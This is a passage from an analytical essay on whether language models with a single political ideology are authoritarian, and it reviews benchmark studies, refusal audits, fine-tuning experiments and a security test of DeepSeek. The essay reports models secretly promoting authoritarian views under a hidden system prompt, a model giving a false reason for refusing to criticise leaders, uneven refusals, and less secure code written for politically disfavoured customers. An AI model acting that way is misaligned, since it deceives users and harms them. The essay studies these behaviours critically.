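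The questionnaire figures make the models look more authoritarian than they are. Einwiller and colleagues compare the figures with zero, because a person with no authoritarian attitudes would reject every authoritarian statement. But picking the fixed answers at random would give a score of 44.7 per cent, so a model that scores 30 per cent rejects authoritarian statements more often than chance would. Three of the 15 questionnaires also measure supposed causes of authoritarianism, such as the belief that the world is a dangerous place, and agreeing with that may reflect only pessimism.

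The estimates for written answers are also very uncertain. Three AI judges read each answer, and it counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. Checked against human labels, this method caught 38 per cent of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others. The researchers corrected for both errors with the formula

p = (p̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where p̂ is the share the judges flagged, TPR is the share of authoritarian answers they caught, and FPR is the share of other answers they wrongly flagged. If the judges flag 10 per cent of a model's answers, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20 per cent. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it also nearly triples any error in the flagged share. The highest estimate, 79 per cent, has a confidence interval from 52 to 100.

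The most important result here is the correlation of 0.01, which means that a model's agreement with a statement about law and order didn't predict what it would write for a user. With only 14 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a multiple-choice test is still not enough evidence to call a model authoritarian. The models' answers also didn't group into submission, aggression and conventionalism as people's answers do. The models often expressed conventionalism on the questionnaires, but in the realistic tasks they expressed submission most often. Aggression was rare in their written answers to the questionnaires but common in the scenarios. Authoritarianism may therefore not be a single stable trait in language models.

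Einwiller and colleagues then used a system prompt to instruct every model to promote authoritarian views secretly. On the questionnaires with written answers, 15 of the 17 models became more authoritarian, and most went from rejecting the statements to accepting them. The effect on realistic tasks was also very large. The two exceptions were YandexGPT 5, which barely changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which became slightly less authoritarian.

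None of the 17 was a one-ideology model, so the benchmark can't show whether such models are worse. But it shows that an operator can get authoritarian output from most general-purpose models with a short hidden instruction, without training them on a single doctrine.

### Does a model's country of origin matter?

The three highest-scoring models on this benchmark were Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from Europe and GigaChat from Russia. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin doesn't predict how authoritarian it is, but other researchers have concluded that it does.

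In *Artificial Authority*, Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2025) tested six models for right-wing authoritarianism and preference for social hierarchy, and asked them two sets of survey questions about democracy. They combined the results into an index from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most democratic. Poland's PLLuM scored 100, France's Le Chat 96, ChatGPT 79, China's DeepSeek 33, Russia's GigaChat 20, and the United Arab Emirates' JAIS 0.

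The index exaggerates the differences because it gives the lowest-scoring model a 0, however democratic that model's answers are. All six models scored 89 or 90 out of 90 on the importance of free elections, free speech and similar principles. On the authoritarianism scale, even JAIS was on the democratic side of the midpoint. The researchers also questioned each model in the main language of its own country, so the differences could come from the language rather than the model.

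There is good evidence that the language of a prompt affects how authoritarian a model's answers are. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave the F-scale to eight models in English and Mandarin. Scores run from 1 to 6 (most authoritarian), and Americans in the 1950s averaged about 3.8. In English, every model scored below the midpoint of 3.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest at 1.89. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, rose from about 2.8 to 3.86.

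The same researchers asked the models 39 survey questions about each of the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether the leader can get things done. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). In English, the models rated democratic leaders an average of 0.17 higher than authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, the gap was only 0.11, but every model still rated democratic leaders higher. The higher ratings for authoritarian leaders in Mandarin partly reflect higher ratings for leaders in general. Ministral, for example, rated authoritarian leaders 0.48 higher in Mandarin than in English, but it also rated democratic leaders 0.34 higher.

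Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models for role models of 222 nationalities. In English, 38 per cent of the names were political figures, and about 36 per cent of those were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. This is limited evidence of admiration, because the models often seem to have used "role model" to mean an important person, and a country with a long history of dictatorship has few democratic leaders to name. Adding a definition of the term reduced the number of dictators named but didn't eliminate them.

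Where a model comes from also seems to matter. In Buyl and colleagues' study of political figures, the models from Arab countries stood out most. They were less favourable than the others to figures associated with freedom and human rights, and more favourable to those associated with centralised power.

These results conflict less than they seem. Einwiller and colleagues used only English, which removes the effect of language, and they tested no model from the Arab world, the region that differed most in the other two studies. Their only Chinese models were DeepSeek and Qwen, and Alibaba appears to build Qwen with foreign customers in mind. Two of their four Russian models, T-Pro and QVikhr, are adaptations of Qwen, so the label "Russian" is a poor guide to where those models got their attitudes. The studies also measured different things. A model's answers can reflect its country's view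 of particular dissidents and presidents without supporting the idea that children should learn obedience. A model's origin probably affects its answers about its own country's politics more than its general attitude to authority.

### Telling a model to hold an ideology

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos ran the closest test of the link between ideology and authoritarian attitudes. They gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok both the right-wing and left-wing authoritarianism scales, and told them to answer as people with political views ranging from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". They collected more than 10,000 answers and compared them with those of a human sample.

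With no political instruction, the models' right-wing authoritarianism was about half the typical human level. When told to answer as extreme conservatives, they scored well above real people on the far right for right-wing authoritarianism and below them for left-wing authoritarianism. When told to answer as extreme liberals, some models came close to the human level of left-wing authoritarianism, but the three models' scores differed a lot.

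The instructions named a political position and a country but didn't mention obedience or punishment. The models added those, probably because their training text is full of caricatures of the far right. A developer who asks for a strong conservative could therefore get a character more authoritarian than most strong conservatives. Fine-tuning carries the same risk, since in the experiments described earlier, training on slanted answers about economics made a model more extreme on race.

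But this effect comes from how models portray particular ideologies, and it varied with the ideology and the model. It doesn't show that having only one ideology produces authoritarian attitudes whatever the ideology is. Researchers could test that by training copies of one model on Catholic, liberal, anarchist and fascist doctrine and comparing what the copies write in realistic tasks, but none of these studies did.

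### Refusing to criticise autocrats

A model can also restrict political speech without expressing a liking for authority. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives examples. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

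The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times the Board asked, and did the same for King Charles. It refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the king of Thailand. Some refusals included the false explanation that it doesn't write such material about any political leader.

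When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, so admiration for the restrictive governments doesn't explain their refusals. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, but the reason they usually gave was the danger to protesters.

The Oversight Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, which protects free speech well, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Refusal rates also differ between companies. Grok 4 Fast never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 23 per cent of requests about permissive places and 24 per cent of those about restrictive ones.

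Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which deals mainly with American politics. In the Board's test, it refused 16 per cent of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59 per cent of those about restrictive ones. The two tests used different system prompts, so the comparison is rough. But the same model can treat Democrats and Republicans almost equally and still give little help to a Saudi dissident. Balance between left and right doesn't protect people's ability to criticise those in power or organise against them.

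Claude isn't an authoritarian model on this evidence, because nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect the Saudi crown prince. But a government could demand the same refusals to protect him.

### Testing the four premises

The argument that a model with only one ideology is inherently authoritarian has four premises: no language model is politically neutral, a model with only one ideology excludes other views, excluding other views is authoritarian, and the model's harmless side uses don't change that judgement.

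The first premise is true in the limited sense that no model is neutral against every baseline, and most current models also treat political sides somewhat unequally. But this gives little support to the conclusion that a one-ideology model is inherently authoritarian. If falling short of neutrality made a model authoritarian, ordinary chatbots would be authoritarian too, and the word would no longer distinguish one-ideology models from the rest.

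Contrary to the second premise, a model can speak from one doctrine without hiding the others. Magisterium AI, a service from the company Longbeard, bases its answers on Catholic Church documents. Such an assistant can say that the Church considers abortion gravely wrong and also explain accurately why many people disagree. A political party could likewise offer an assistant that defends its tax plan and describes rival parties' plans in terms those parties would accept.

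Training a model on a doctrine doesn't guarantee one-sided answers either. Gab's Arya was meant to be conservative but still gave many left-leaning answers. Teuken, a German model, has looser commitments. Its developers designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and Buyl and colleagues found that it described politicians in a clearly different way from other models when it answered in French or Spanish. Teuken has a deliberate slant of a sort, but that seems a poor reason to call it authoritarian.

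A developer could train a model to refuse to describe any view but its own. The second premise would then be true, and the argument would depend on the third. An anarchist model that never explained why anyone might want a state would be dogmatic and a bad way to learn political theory. But it would tell users to obey nobody, and it couldn't stop them from reading Hobbes's defence of the state. A liberal model might never argue for censorship but still defend the right of people who favour it to publish. Both models exclude other views from their own answers, as a pamphlet does, and neither is authoritarian in attitude or effect.

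An anarchist doctrine doesn't by itself keep a model from being authoritarian, however. If the model urged users to shut down opposing newspapers and attack landlords, it would express the attitudes that the left-wing scale measures. The answer depends on whether the doctrine accepts that its opponents may speak and live in peace, and doctrines differ on that.

The third premise is true only of the kind of exclusion a censor practises, and most one-ideology models can't do that. The fourth premise doesn't change this, because it is only a reply to a defence of the model. For the argument to work, a critic would have to add that the model's users have no other realistic source, and whether that is true depends on the users' situation.

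### A general assistant with one voice

Critics have a better case if they start from how a chatbot differs from a pamphlet. Suppose a student uses a general-purpose assistant for algebra, spelling and French verbs, and it is nearly always right. One day she asks about land reform. It answers in the same calm tone, but from a single doctrine. When she objects, it has a reply, and it has another for her next objection. She can't tell which arguments are missing, because nothing in the answers shows that they were left out. After a few years, she has practiced asking one authority and accepting what it says thousands of times.

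On this view, users learn submission from the product whatever its doctrine, so an assistant that expressed only liberal views would do the same harm. The developer built this feature in, so it doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the product. In that sense, a model with only one ideology might be inherently authoritarian.

This argument has some support. Fisher and colleagues point out that knowing about a model's bias doesn't always protect users from it. A chatbot, unlike a pamphlet, can also adapt its arguments to each person. Buyl and colleagues warn that if one or a few models dominate in some part of society, the text produced there may gradually shift towards those models' outlook.

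However, much of the argument depends on the assistant being presented as general-purpose. If the student reads on the first screen that a socialist party built it, she knows what kind of answer to expect about land reform and can ask someone else. The label won't remove all its influence, but it gives her a reason to look for the missing arguments.

The worry about deference also applies to balanced models. An assistant that presents each side fairly may earn more trust than any party's chatbot, and a student who asks it everything still learns to rely on one source. If deference is the problem, a neutral assistant with a billion users could be more dangerous than a communist one with ten thousand. The neutral assistant is a better teacher because it shows its users that people disagree, but a model that doesn't do this isn't necessarily authoritarian.

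The claim about habits is also untested, because the studies here measure what models write and none follows users for years to see whether they become more obedient. Some might, while others might learn to argue by disagreeing with a model that never concedes a point. A narrower but important part of the argument still holds. An assistant that hides its doctrine from people who depend on it can limit what they think to ask.

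### Methods that suit a censor

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who develop alignment methods, the techniques for making models behave well, are unintentionally building tools for censors. A developer can use the same method to train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or questions about a massacre, because the method works regardless of whose values it enforces.

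The argument applies at every stage where a political line can enter a model. For example, filters that remove pornography from pretraining text can also remove mentions of a historical event. Ball and Hackemann add that each improvement in these methods also makes them more effective for censors.

A model's firmness can protect its users or be used against them. Claude Haiku 4.5 protected its users when it resisted an operator who wanted secret authoritarian propaganda. But a state could want an equally firm model that no citizen could get to confirm that a massacre happened.

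Some people conclude that researchers should stop work on alignment. Ball and Hackemann disagree, because badly aligned models can encourage suicide or help terrorists, and the danger grows as models act more independently. A libertarian might defend stopping by saying that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody asks Microsoft to inspect Word documents. Such a critic may even welcome jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because they help people in repressive countries, as tools for evading internet blocks do.

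Others think the risk is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor can ban foreign models, as China has done, and because courts in democracies can stop officials from dictating what a model says. But people know that something is missing when a model is banned, while they may not notice that an answer is slanted. Whether courts can stop officials also depends on the country, and Ball and Hackemann note that the United States constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

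Their argument is a good reason to worry about who controls a model, but it counts against the claim that a model with only one ideology is inherently authoritarian. If the same methods can produce a tolerant assistant or a censor's assistant, we can't tell which one a developer has built from the methods alone, or from the fact that the model has a single ideology. We also need to know what the model withholds from people, and on whose behalf.

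### When a single ideology becomes a means of control

Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as free expression and access to information. They also count it as misuse if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor do anything about it. Their definition covers more than authoritarianism, but it contains the four conditions that separate the troubling cases above from the harmless ones:

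- **Concealment:** users don't know that the model speaks for a doctrine, or that it leaves things out.
- **No alternative:** users can't realistically get the missing information or help elsewhere.
- **Suppression of dissent:** the model keeps people from learning about, expressing or organising opposition.
- **Service to unaccountable power:** it does this for people who rule over the users and whom the users can neither remove nor escape.

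No single condition is enough to make a model authoritarian. A shop's chatbot that secretly promotes the owner's politics is dishonest, but it has nothing to do with government. Speakers of a small language may have only one good model, which is unfortunate but not authoritarian if its makers try to be fair. A model might refuse to help with protests because the company that runs it fears lawsuits. An unelected ruler's office could run an openly labelled assistant that praises the ruler, which would be propaganda, but people could ignore it if they were still free to use any other model.

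A model becomes an instrument of authoritarian control when it suppresses dissent on behalf of unaccountable power and users can't easily avoid it. Either concealment or a lack of alternatives is enough to make it hard to avoid. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Concealed? | No alternative? | Suppresses dissent? | Serves unaccountable power? | Authoritarian control? |
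|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly Catholic assistant that describes other views fairly | No | No | No | No, because users can leave the Church and the service | No |
| Libertarian model hidden in a school's homework app | Yes | Partly, because pupils must use the app | No | No, if the school answers to parents and voters | No, but it deceives pupils |
| Ruling party's assistant in a country that blocks independent models | Yes, because answers look impartial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
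| Assistant that treats left and right alike but must refuse all help with protests, in the same country | No, because users see the refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The homework app is wrong for a different reason. It influences children without telling them or their parents. It would be closer to the third case if the state made every school use it and trained the model to attack the opposition.

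The third case is close to reality. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator revealed plans in May 2024 for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. Every other registered service in China must also follow the state's content rules. The same chatbot would be closer to a reference book for a foreign scholar who used it to study official doctrine and still had access to every other source.

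The last case has no left-right ideology, but it still meets the rule. So having one doctrine is neither necessary nor sufficient for authoritarian control. It does make such control easier, because a ruling party that already has a model trained to express only its views has less to do before it can silence everyone else.

Two of the conditions, the lack of an alternative and service to unaccountable power, depend on the world around a model. A party's assistant could therefore become a tool of authoritarian control without any change to its weights. If the party won an election, abolished the next one and blocked every rival model, the same answers the assistant gave during the campaign would become censorship.

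A chatbot that sincerely argues for fascism in every answer expresses authoritarian attitudes wherever it runs, because fascism demands submission to a leader and approves of violence against his enemies. In that sense the chatbot is inherently authoritarian, but the reason is its fascism rather than its having only one ideology. Whether it also controls anyone depends on who runs it and whether its users can use another one.

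## Do minor harmless uses change the judgement of a model's main use?

People who defend a model with a political line often point out that it does other things too. This defence covers two very different cases. In the first, a ministry builds a chatbot to spread its doctrine, and the chatbot also writes recipes. Propaganda is its main use, both in what the ministry intended and in most of its conversations. In the second, a company builds a coding assistant that repeats one party's position on the rare occasions when somebody asks about politics. Its main use is coding, which is harmless, and the political line is a minor addition.

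The fact that the ministry's chatbot also writes recipes is a weak defence of it, because nobody objected to the recipes. The coding assistant has a better defence, at least against someone who calls the whole product a propaganda machine, because it almost always writes code. But that doesn't make its political answers any fairer.

### Can a tool have politics?

Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, claimed that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technology is small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses it stays in charge. Authoritarian technology is centralised and immensely powerful. It began with the labour armies of the first kings and now supplies people with food, transport, medical care and entertainment. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe" because people get these goods only if they accept whatever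 the system provides, in the quantities it requires.

On this view, harmless uses don't excuse the system, because they are how it gains power over people. The ministry's recipes would be part of the bribe. Mumford accepts that the benefits are real, which makes his argument harder to dismiss. But, like the worry about deference, his argument applies just as well to a balanced assistant, so we can't use it to identify what is wrong with a partisan one. Mumford also attributes the danger to a whole way of organising society rather than to any particular invention, and a single model is only a small part of that.

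In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines. In the mid-1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The castings were worse and cost more than before. But McCormick was fighting the union of skilled moulders, and by the time he abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone. The machines were used only to make castings, so a count of their uses would have missed their role in that fight.

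Winner's more famous example is the bridges over the parkways on Long Island. He says the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, replies that the story is untrue. He traces it to a biography of Moses that relied on two interviews, one with a planner recalling the bridges almost half a century after Moses built them. The McCormick example makes the same point and doesn't depend on the bridge story.

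Winner also considers a stronger claim, that some technologies are political by nature. Some may require a particular arrangement of power, as the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command. Others only suit one arrangement better than another, and supporters of solar power say it suits local democracy. Language models don't require a particular arrangement, since anybody can run a small one at home. The largest are expensive enough to suit central control, but their owners can still give them different political lines or none. A model's politics therefore comes mostly from choices its makers could have made differently.

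### The case for neutral tools

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) that artefacts don't contain values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, presents Pitt's argument as two premises, that if an artefact contained values in any interesting sense we could identify them by examining it, and that we can't. Pitt imagines looking at the plans for one of Moses's bridges and asking someone to point to the value. If they point to the height, he sees only a number, like many others in the plans. He also asks whose values a university's football stadium contains, since the president may see prestige in it and the players a route to a professional career. In practice, Pitt worries that people who blame machines will excuse themselves.

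Miller replies that we can often identify values by asking why a feature is there. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. For example, bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, though they may look innocent. The same test works on software. A coding assistant needs a great deal of training on code, but it doesn't need a list of dissidents' names to fix a bug.

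Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks some of his arguments fail. For instance, Miller says that a danger sign embodies safety because its message can't exist without paint and metal. A defender of neutrality can accept that and still say that the same paint and metal could carry a different message. Heyndels replies instead that an artefact is more than its matter, because people make it to do something. Unlike a lump of steel, a hammer can be a bad example of its kind. Historians can learn an artefact's purpose from documents and testimony, and that purpose can be good or bad.

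Heyndels also distinguishes the function a designer intended for an artefact from the functions later users give it. If the original purpose was bad but most later uses are good, he thinks the artefact may come to embody a different value. By that standard, using the ministry's chatbot for a few recipes wouldn't change the value it embodies, but a complete change in how people used it might.

Miller is stricter about the worst cases. He points out that we can always imagine some benefit from an evil practice. Slavery produced economic growth and lower prices, but we don't weigh those benefits against the harm when we judge it. He is right about slavery, but it is less clear that his argument applies to a partisan chatbot, because partisan speech isn't evil in itself and we normally do weigh the good and bad effects of ordinary products.

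### When the tool produces the speech

Pitt's challenge is easier to meet when the tool writes political text. If a chatbot writes that the leader has never made a mistake, anyone can point to the sentence. Unlike a blank sign, which can carry any message, the ministry's model has been trained to produce a particular one, so producing it is the model's function. On Heyndels's account, that is enough to make the model more than neutral matter, even if a defender of neutrality objects that the value is in the text and the model is only a set of numbers.

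A chatbot user's role also differs from a shooter's. Someone who fires a gun chooses the target, but someone who asks a chatbot about land reform doesn't choose the doctrine in the reply. A user who asks for a campaign leaflet does choose its politics, whereas the developer chooses any political line hard-coded into the model.

Pitt could accept most of this. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he says that the emphasis should be on the people who make decisions, including decisions about design and manufacture. He and his critics would disagree about whether the ministry's model has values, but they could agree that the ministry is responsible for what it trained the model to write. Their disagreement may therefore not matter much for assigning blame.

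### How the law treats mixed uses

American copyright law has addressed products that people use both lawfully and unlawfully. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, saying that a recorder need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded a programme to watch it later, which the Court considered fair use. The Court didn't say how much lawful use would be enough.

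*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) was about two companies that distributed free file-sharing software. An expert for the studios estimated that about 90 per cent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The Court ruled unanimously against the companies, holding that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that results. It did not base the ruling on that percentage. The evidence of the companies' aim included their efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy. They had also made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income rose with use.

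The justices disagreed on whether 10 per cent lawful use was enough. Stephen Breyer thought it was, and compared it with the roughly 9 per cent of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had authorised. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the companies had produced too little evidence of lawful use. Each wrote for three justices, so the Supreme Court didn't settle on a percentage.

Congress took another approach in 1998, when it banned the sale of tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The ban applies if a tool's makers designed it primarily to break locks, if it has only limited commercial use for anything else, or if its sellers market it for breaking locks. A tool can therefore be banned even if it has a lawful use, whereas one substantial lawful use can be enough to protect a product under *Sony*.

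These rules suggest three questions to ask about a model with a political line.

| Question | Ministry's chatbot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is it capable of substantial harmless use? (*Sony*) | Yes | Yes |
| Did its makers design it mainly for propaganda, or does it have little other use? (the 1998 statute) | Yes | No |
| Do its makers promote it for propaganda? (*Grokster* and the statute) | Probably | Only if they sell the political line as a feature |

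The first question is nearly useless for language models. Almost any model that can write propaganda can also write recipes, because it learned both in pretraining, so a developer doesn't have to add a harmless use to pass. The other two questions, which are about what the developer did, do distinguish the cases.

The comparison with copyright fails in several ways. Copying a film without permission is usually illegal, so the courts only had to decide who else was responsible for the copying. Political speech is mostly legal, and the US Constitution protects it. A test for mixed uses can't show that a model's political line is wrong.

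The studios were also trying to hold Sony responsible for copying done by the recorders' owners, who chose what to record, whereas a developer who hard-codes a political line supplies the content itself. Sony's involvement with most customers ended when it sold them the machine, but a company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's instructions every day.

The most important difference is that a company could remove the political line from its coding assistant and leave its customers with everything they wanted. The *Sony* rule protects people with lawful uses, who would have lost their recorders if the studios had won. The assistant's usefulness for coding is a good reason not to ban it, but not a reason to keep the political line. This assumes that the political line and the coding ability are separate inside the model, and there is some evidence that they aren't.

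### Do harmless uses stay separate?

In the fine-tuning experiments by Graham and colleagues, a slant learned from economics spread to everyday subjects such as holidays and food but barely affected school arithmetic. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, which leaves little room for a slant. But there are many reasonable places to take the children in August, and the choice between them can reflect the writer's tastes and politics.

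Conversely, training a model for a commercial task can affect its politics, even if the company training it has no political aim. The same researchers trained a model on about 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim had some research behind it and every dose was within the studied range, but the copy stressed whatever would sell the product. Afterwards, the model approved when a user with grandiose delusions reported stopping antipsychotic medication. When asked to speculate about race and intelligence, it argued that groups with lower IQs develop the psychology of an underclass.

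These results suggest that users can't assume a model's political line affects only its political answers. They also suggest that some uses, such as arithmetic, are safer than others. Code may be less safe than it looks, because a program can work and still be insecure, and a customer who only checks that it runs may not notice.

### DeepSeek's code and the word "Tibet"

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politics could affect the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a model DeepSeek has since replaced (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike gave the model ordinary programming tasks and added a few words about the customer. Some additions were neutral, such as "for a financial institution", while others mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement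 banned in China.

According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the testers combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the added words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. They scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The flaws included passwords and keys written directly into the program and careless handling of user input.

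Lawfare, an American site on law and security, reports that 19 per cent of DeepSeek's programs were vulnerable when the request had no added words. The rate for a Western open model was 16 per cent. When the request was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2 per cent, an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms. CrowdStrike's headline figure, that severe flaws became up to 50 per cent more likely, is also a relative increase.

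VentureBeat reports that DeepSeek refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. In one case, the model produced an application with flaws that disappeared when the testers made the same request without the political context.

The test is less conclusive than its size suggests. The testers ran fifty tasks five times for each version of the added words, which produced 250 programs per version. A rate of 27.2 per cent is therefore 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A difference of 20 programs would be unlikely to be chance if the testers had looked at only one version, but they looked at 121, and chance alone could produce one or two this bad. The result would be stronger if most of the politically sensitive versions showed a rise and most of the neutral ones didn't, and a fair test would compare those two groups as a whole.

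People also disagree about the cause. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, treats deliberate sabotage as a possibility, although it notes that Western models' code could also get slightly worse. The Decoder mentions that the training text may instead contain fewer good programs connected with places like Tibet, in which case including the place name would make the model draw on worse examples.

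CrowdStrike suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of training leads to bad behaviour more widely. On this explanation, DeepSeek trained its model to treat certain groups as enemies, and the model then did worse work for them even though nobody asked for that. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, but CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training and couldn't check. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that CrowdStrike thinks other models may have similar triggers.

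Some earlier results make it less likely that a Chinese political line alone explains the flawed code. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Washington Post report, says that 22.8 per cent of DeepSeek's programs for industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1 per cent when the customer was the Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61 per cent of requests from that group. Western developers also train their models not to help terrorists, so a model with no Chinese political line might also write worse code for the Islamic State, and perhaps for any customer it had learned to associate with danger.

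Sabotage is the least likely explanation, because a saboteur would presumably want more than eight extra flawed programs in every hundred. Whatever the cause, if the effect is real, a Tibetan engineer could choose DeepSeek only for its code, never ask it about politics, and still get a less secure program because of where she lives. Researchers could check whether the effect is real by repeating the test on several Chinese and Western models, with each country's unpopular groups among the customers.

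### Influence through ordinary use

People may encounter a model's political line while using it for something else, even if that line appears only in its political answers. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one written by GPT-4o in response to either a plain request or instructions to take a liberal or conservative slant. All of GPT-4o's accounts were factually accurate.

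Participants then answered questions about strikes and school curricula, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default account averaged 3.57. The liberal version moved readers of all political views to the left, while the conservative version mainly moved people who were already conservative.

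A tenth of a point is a small effect. The researchers chose obscure events because they expected people to have firm opinions about famous ones, so the effect would probably be even smaller for an event like the September 11 attacks. The comparison shows only that the two accounts left readers with slightly different opinions, not that GPT-4o was biased and Wikipedia wasn't. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says that such effects might accumulate over many uses, but nobody has shown that they do. They could also fade within a day, or cancel out as people read other things.

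A writing assistant can influence people who haven't asked it for information. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that was set to favour one side when it suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The subject wasn't a party issue, but the method would work equally well for one that was.

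Governments mixed useful and political material long before chatbots. In *Capturing Clicks* (2021), Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan examined the titles of 197,303 posts by 213 Chinese city governments on the messaging service WeChat. Officials used sensational headlines, and sometimes lifestyle tips, to attract readers to accounts that also carried propaganda. Recipes could serve the same political purpose by attracting users to the ministry's chatbot, which would make them part of its main use.

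Entertainment can also carry the message itself. For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao ran three experiments with more than 6,800 people in China, using clips from television dramas and state-backed social media accounts. Nationalist clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. The clips didn't improve viewers' opinion of the Chinese government's performance. Making propaganda entertaining therefore doesn't guarantee that it achieves everything its makers want, and a chatbot's recipes might attract users without increasing support for the ministry.

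### Half a per cent of 100 million

A small share of a popular product's conversations can be a very large number. Suppose, using invented figures, that the coding assistant has 100 million conversations a day, 0.5 per cent of them about politics, while the ministry's chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day.

| | Coding assistant | Ministry's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
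| Share about politics | 0.5% | 90% |
| Political conversations a day | 500,000 | 18,000 |
| What its makers built it for | Writing code | Spreading a doctrine |

The ministry's chatbot is the political one if we judge by share of use or by purpose. But the coding assistant has about 28 times as many political conversations, so the ministry's chatbot would have to be about 28 times as persuasive in each conversation to have the same total effect.

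The larger number may overstate the company's influence. If the company's line covers only a tenth of political topics, it affects 50,000 conversations a day, which is still nearly three times the chatbot's total. Some users will have several conversations, so the number of people is lower. Many of them will also have other sources, while the ministry may have blocked other sources for its chatbot's users. OpenAI's very low estimate of political bias in ChatGPT's answers may understate the influence, because it gives a share without the total.

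These measures lead to different judgements because each suits a different question. Purpose matters most for blame. The ministry set out to spread propaganda and would deserve blame for that even if the chatbot had only 12 users. A company whose coding assistant picked up a slant by accident deserves less, at least until somebody tells it about the slant. Heyndels adds that ignorance can itself be blameworthy, since people who make products for mass use have a duty to look for the harm those products might do. Not having checked is a poor excuse when a product handles 100 million conversations a day.

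For regulation, the number of people reached matters more. An official with a small staff and no interest in anyone's motives would examine the coding assistant first. Examining it first doesn't justify treating it as propaganda or banning it, because most of its users would lose something useful for no reason. Reach isn't the only consideration. If a state let people use only this assistant and had it hide news of protests, the assistant would be a means of authoritarian control, even if people rarely asked about protests.

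A user has the most reason to care what share of use is political, but she should consider her own use. A programmer who never discusses politics can reasonably choose the assistant for its code, provided that its political line doesn't affect the code. A history teacher choosing a model for a class has little reason to be reassured that 99.5 per cent of other people's conversations aren't about politics.

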